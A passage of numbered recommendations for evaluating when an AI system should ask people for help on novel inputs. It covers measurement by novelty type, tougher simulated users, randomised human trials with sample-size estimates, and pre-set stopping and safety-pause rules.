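4. **Measure all three levels for each type of novelty.** An average over types would have hidden the trial in which DCA-SS never asked. Plot the outcome against human time for a range of thresholds, and count requests for some time after each answer, since an explanation that saves work does so later.
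5. **Make the simulated user less helpful.** Repeat the comparison with missing, late, vague and wrong answers, and with more than one language model playing the user. If the ranking of the policies changes, report that as a result.
6. **Test the best two or three policies with people.** Assign policies at random, and reset the system between participants, because something that one person has explained is no longer novel for the next. Distinguishing success rates of 70% and 80% takes about 290 independent tasks per policy, with a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is. Several tasks from one person count for less than the same number from different people.
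7. **Write down the stopping rules before starting.** End the study at a fixed number of novel inputs, since a thousand familiar ones add little information about misses. Ending it as soon as one policy is ahead would favour lucky results, unless the analysis allows for repeated looks at the data. Set a separate rule for safety, such as pausing the system after any irreversible error, or when random checks show that too many unflagged inputs go wrong. If people check 300 of those at random and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. For the assistant with 1,000 documents, that would be about nine misfiled ones.
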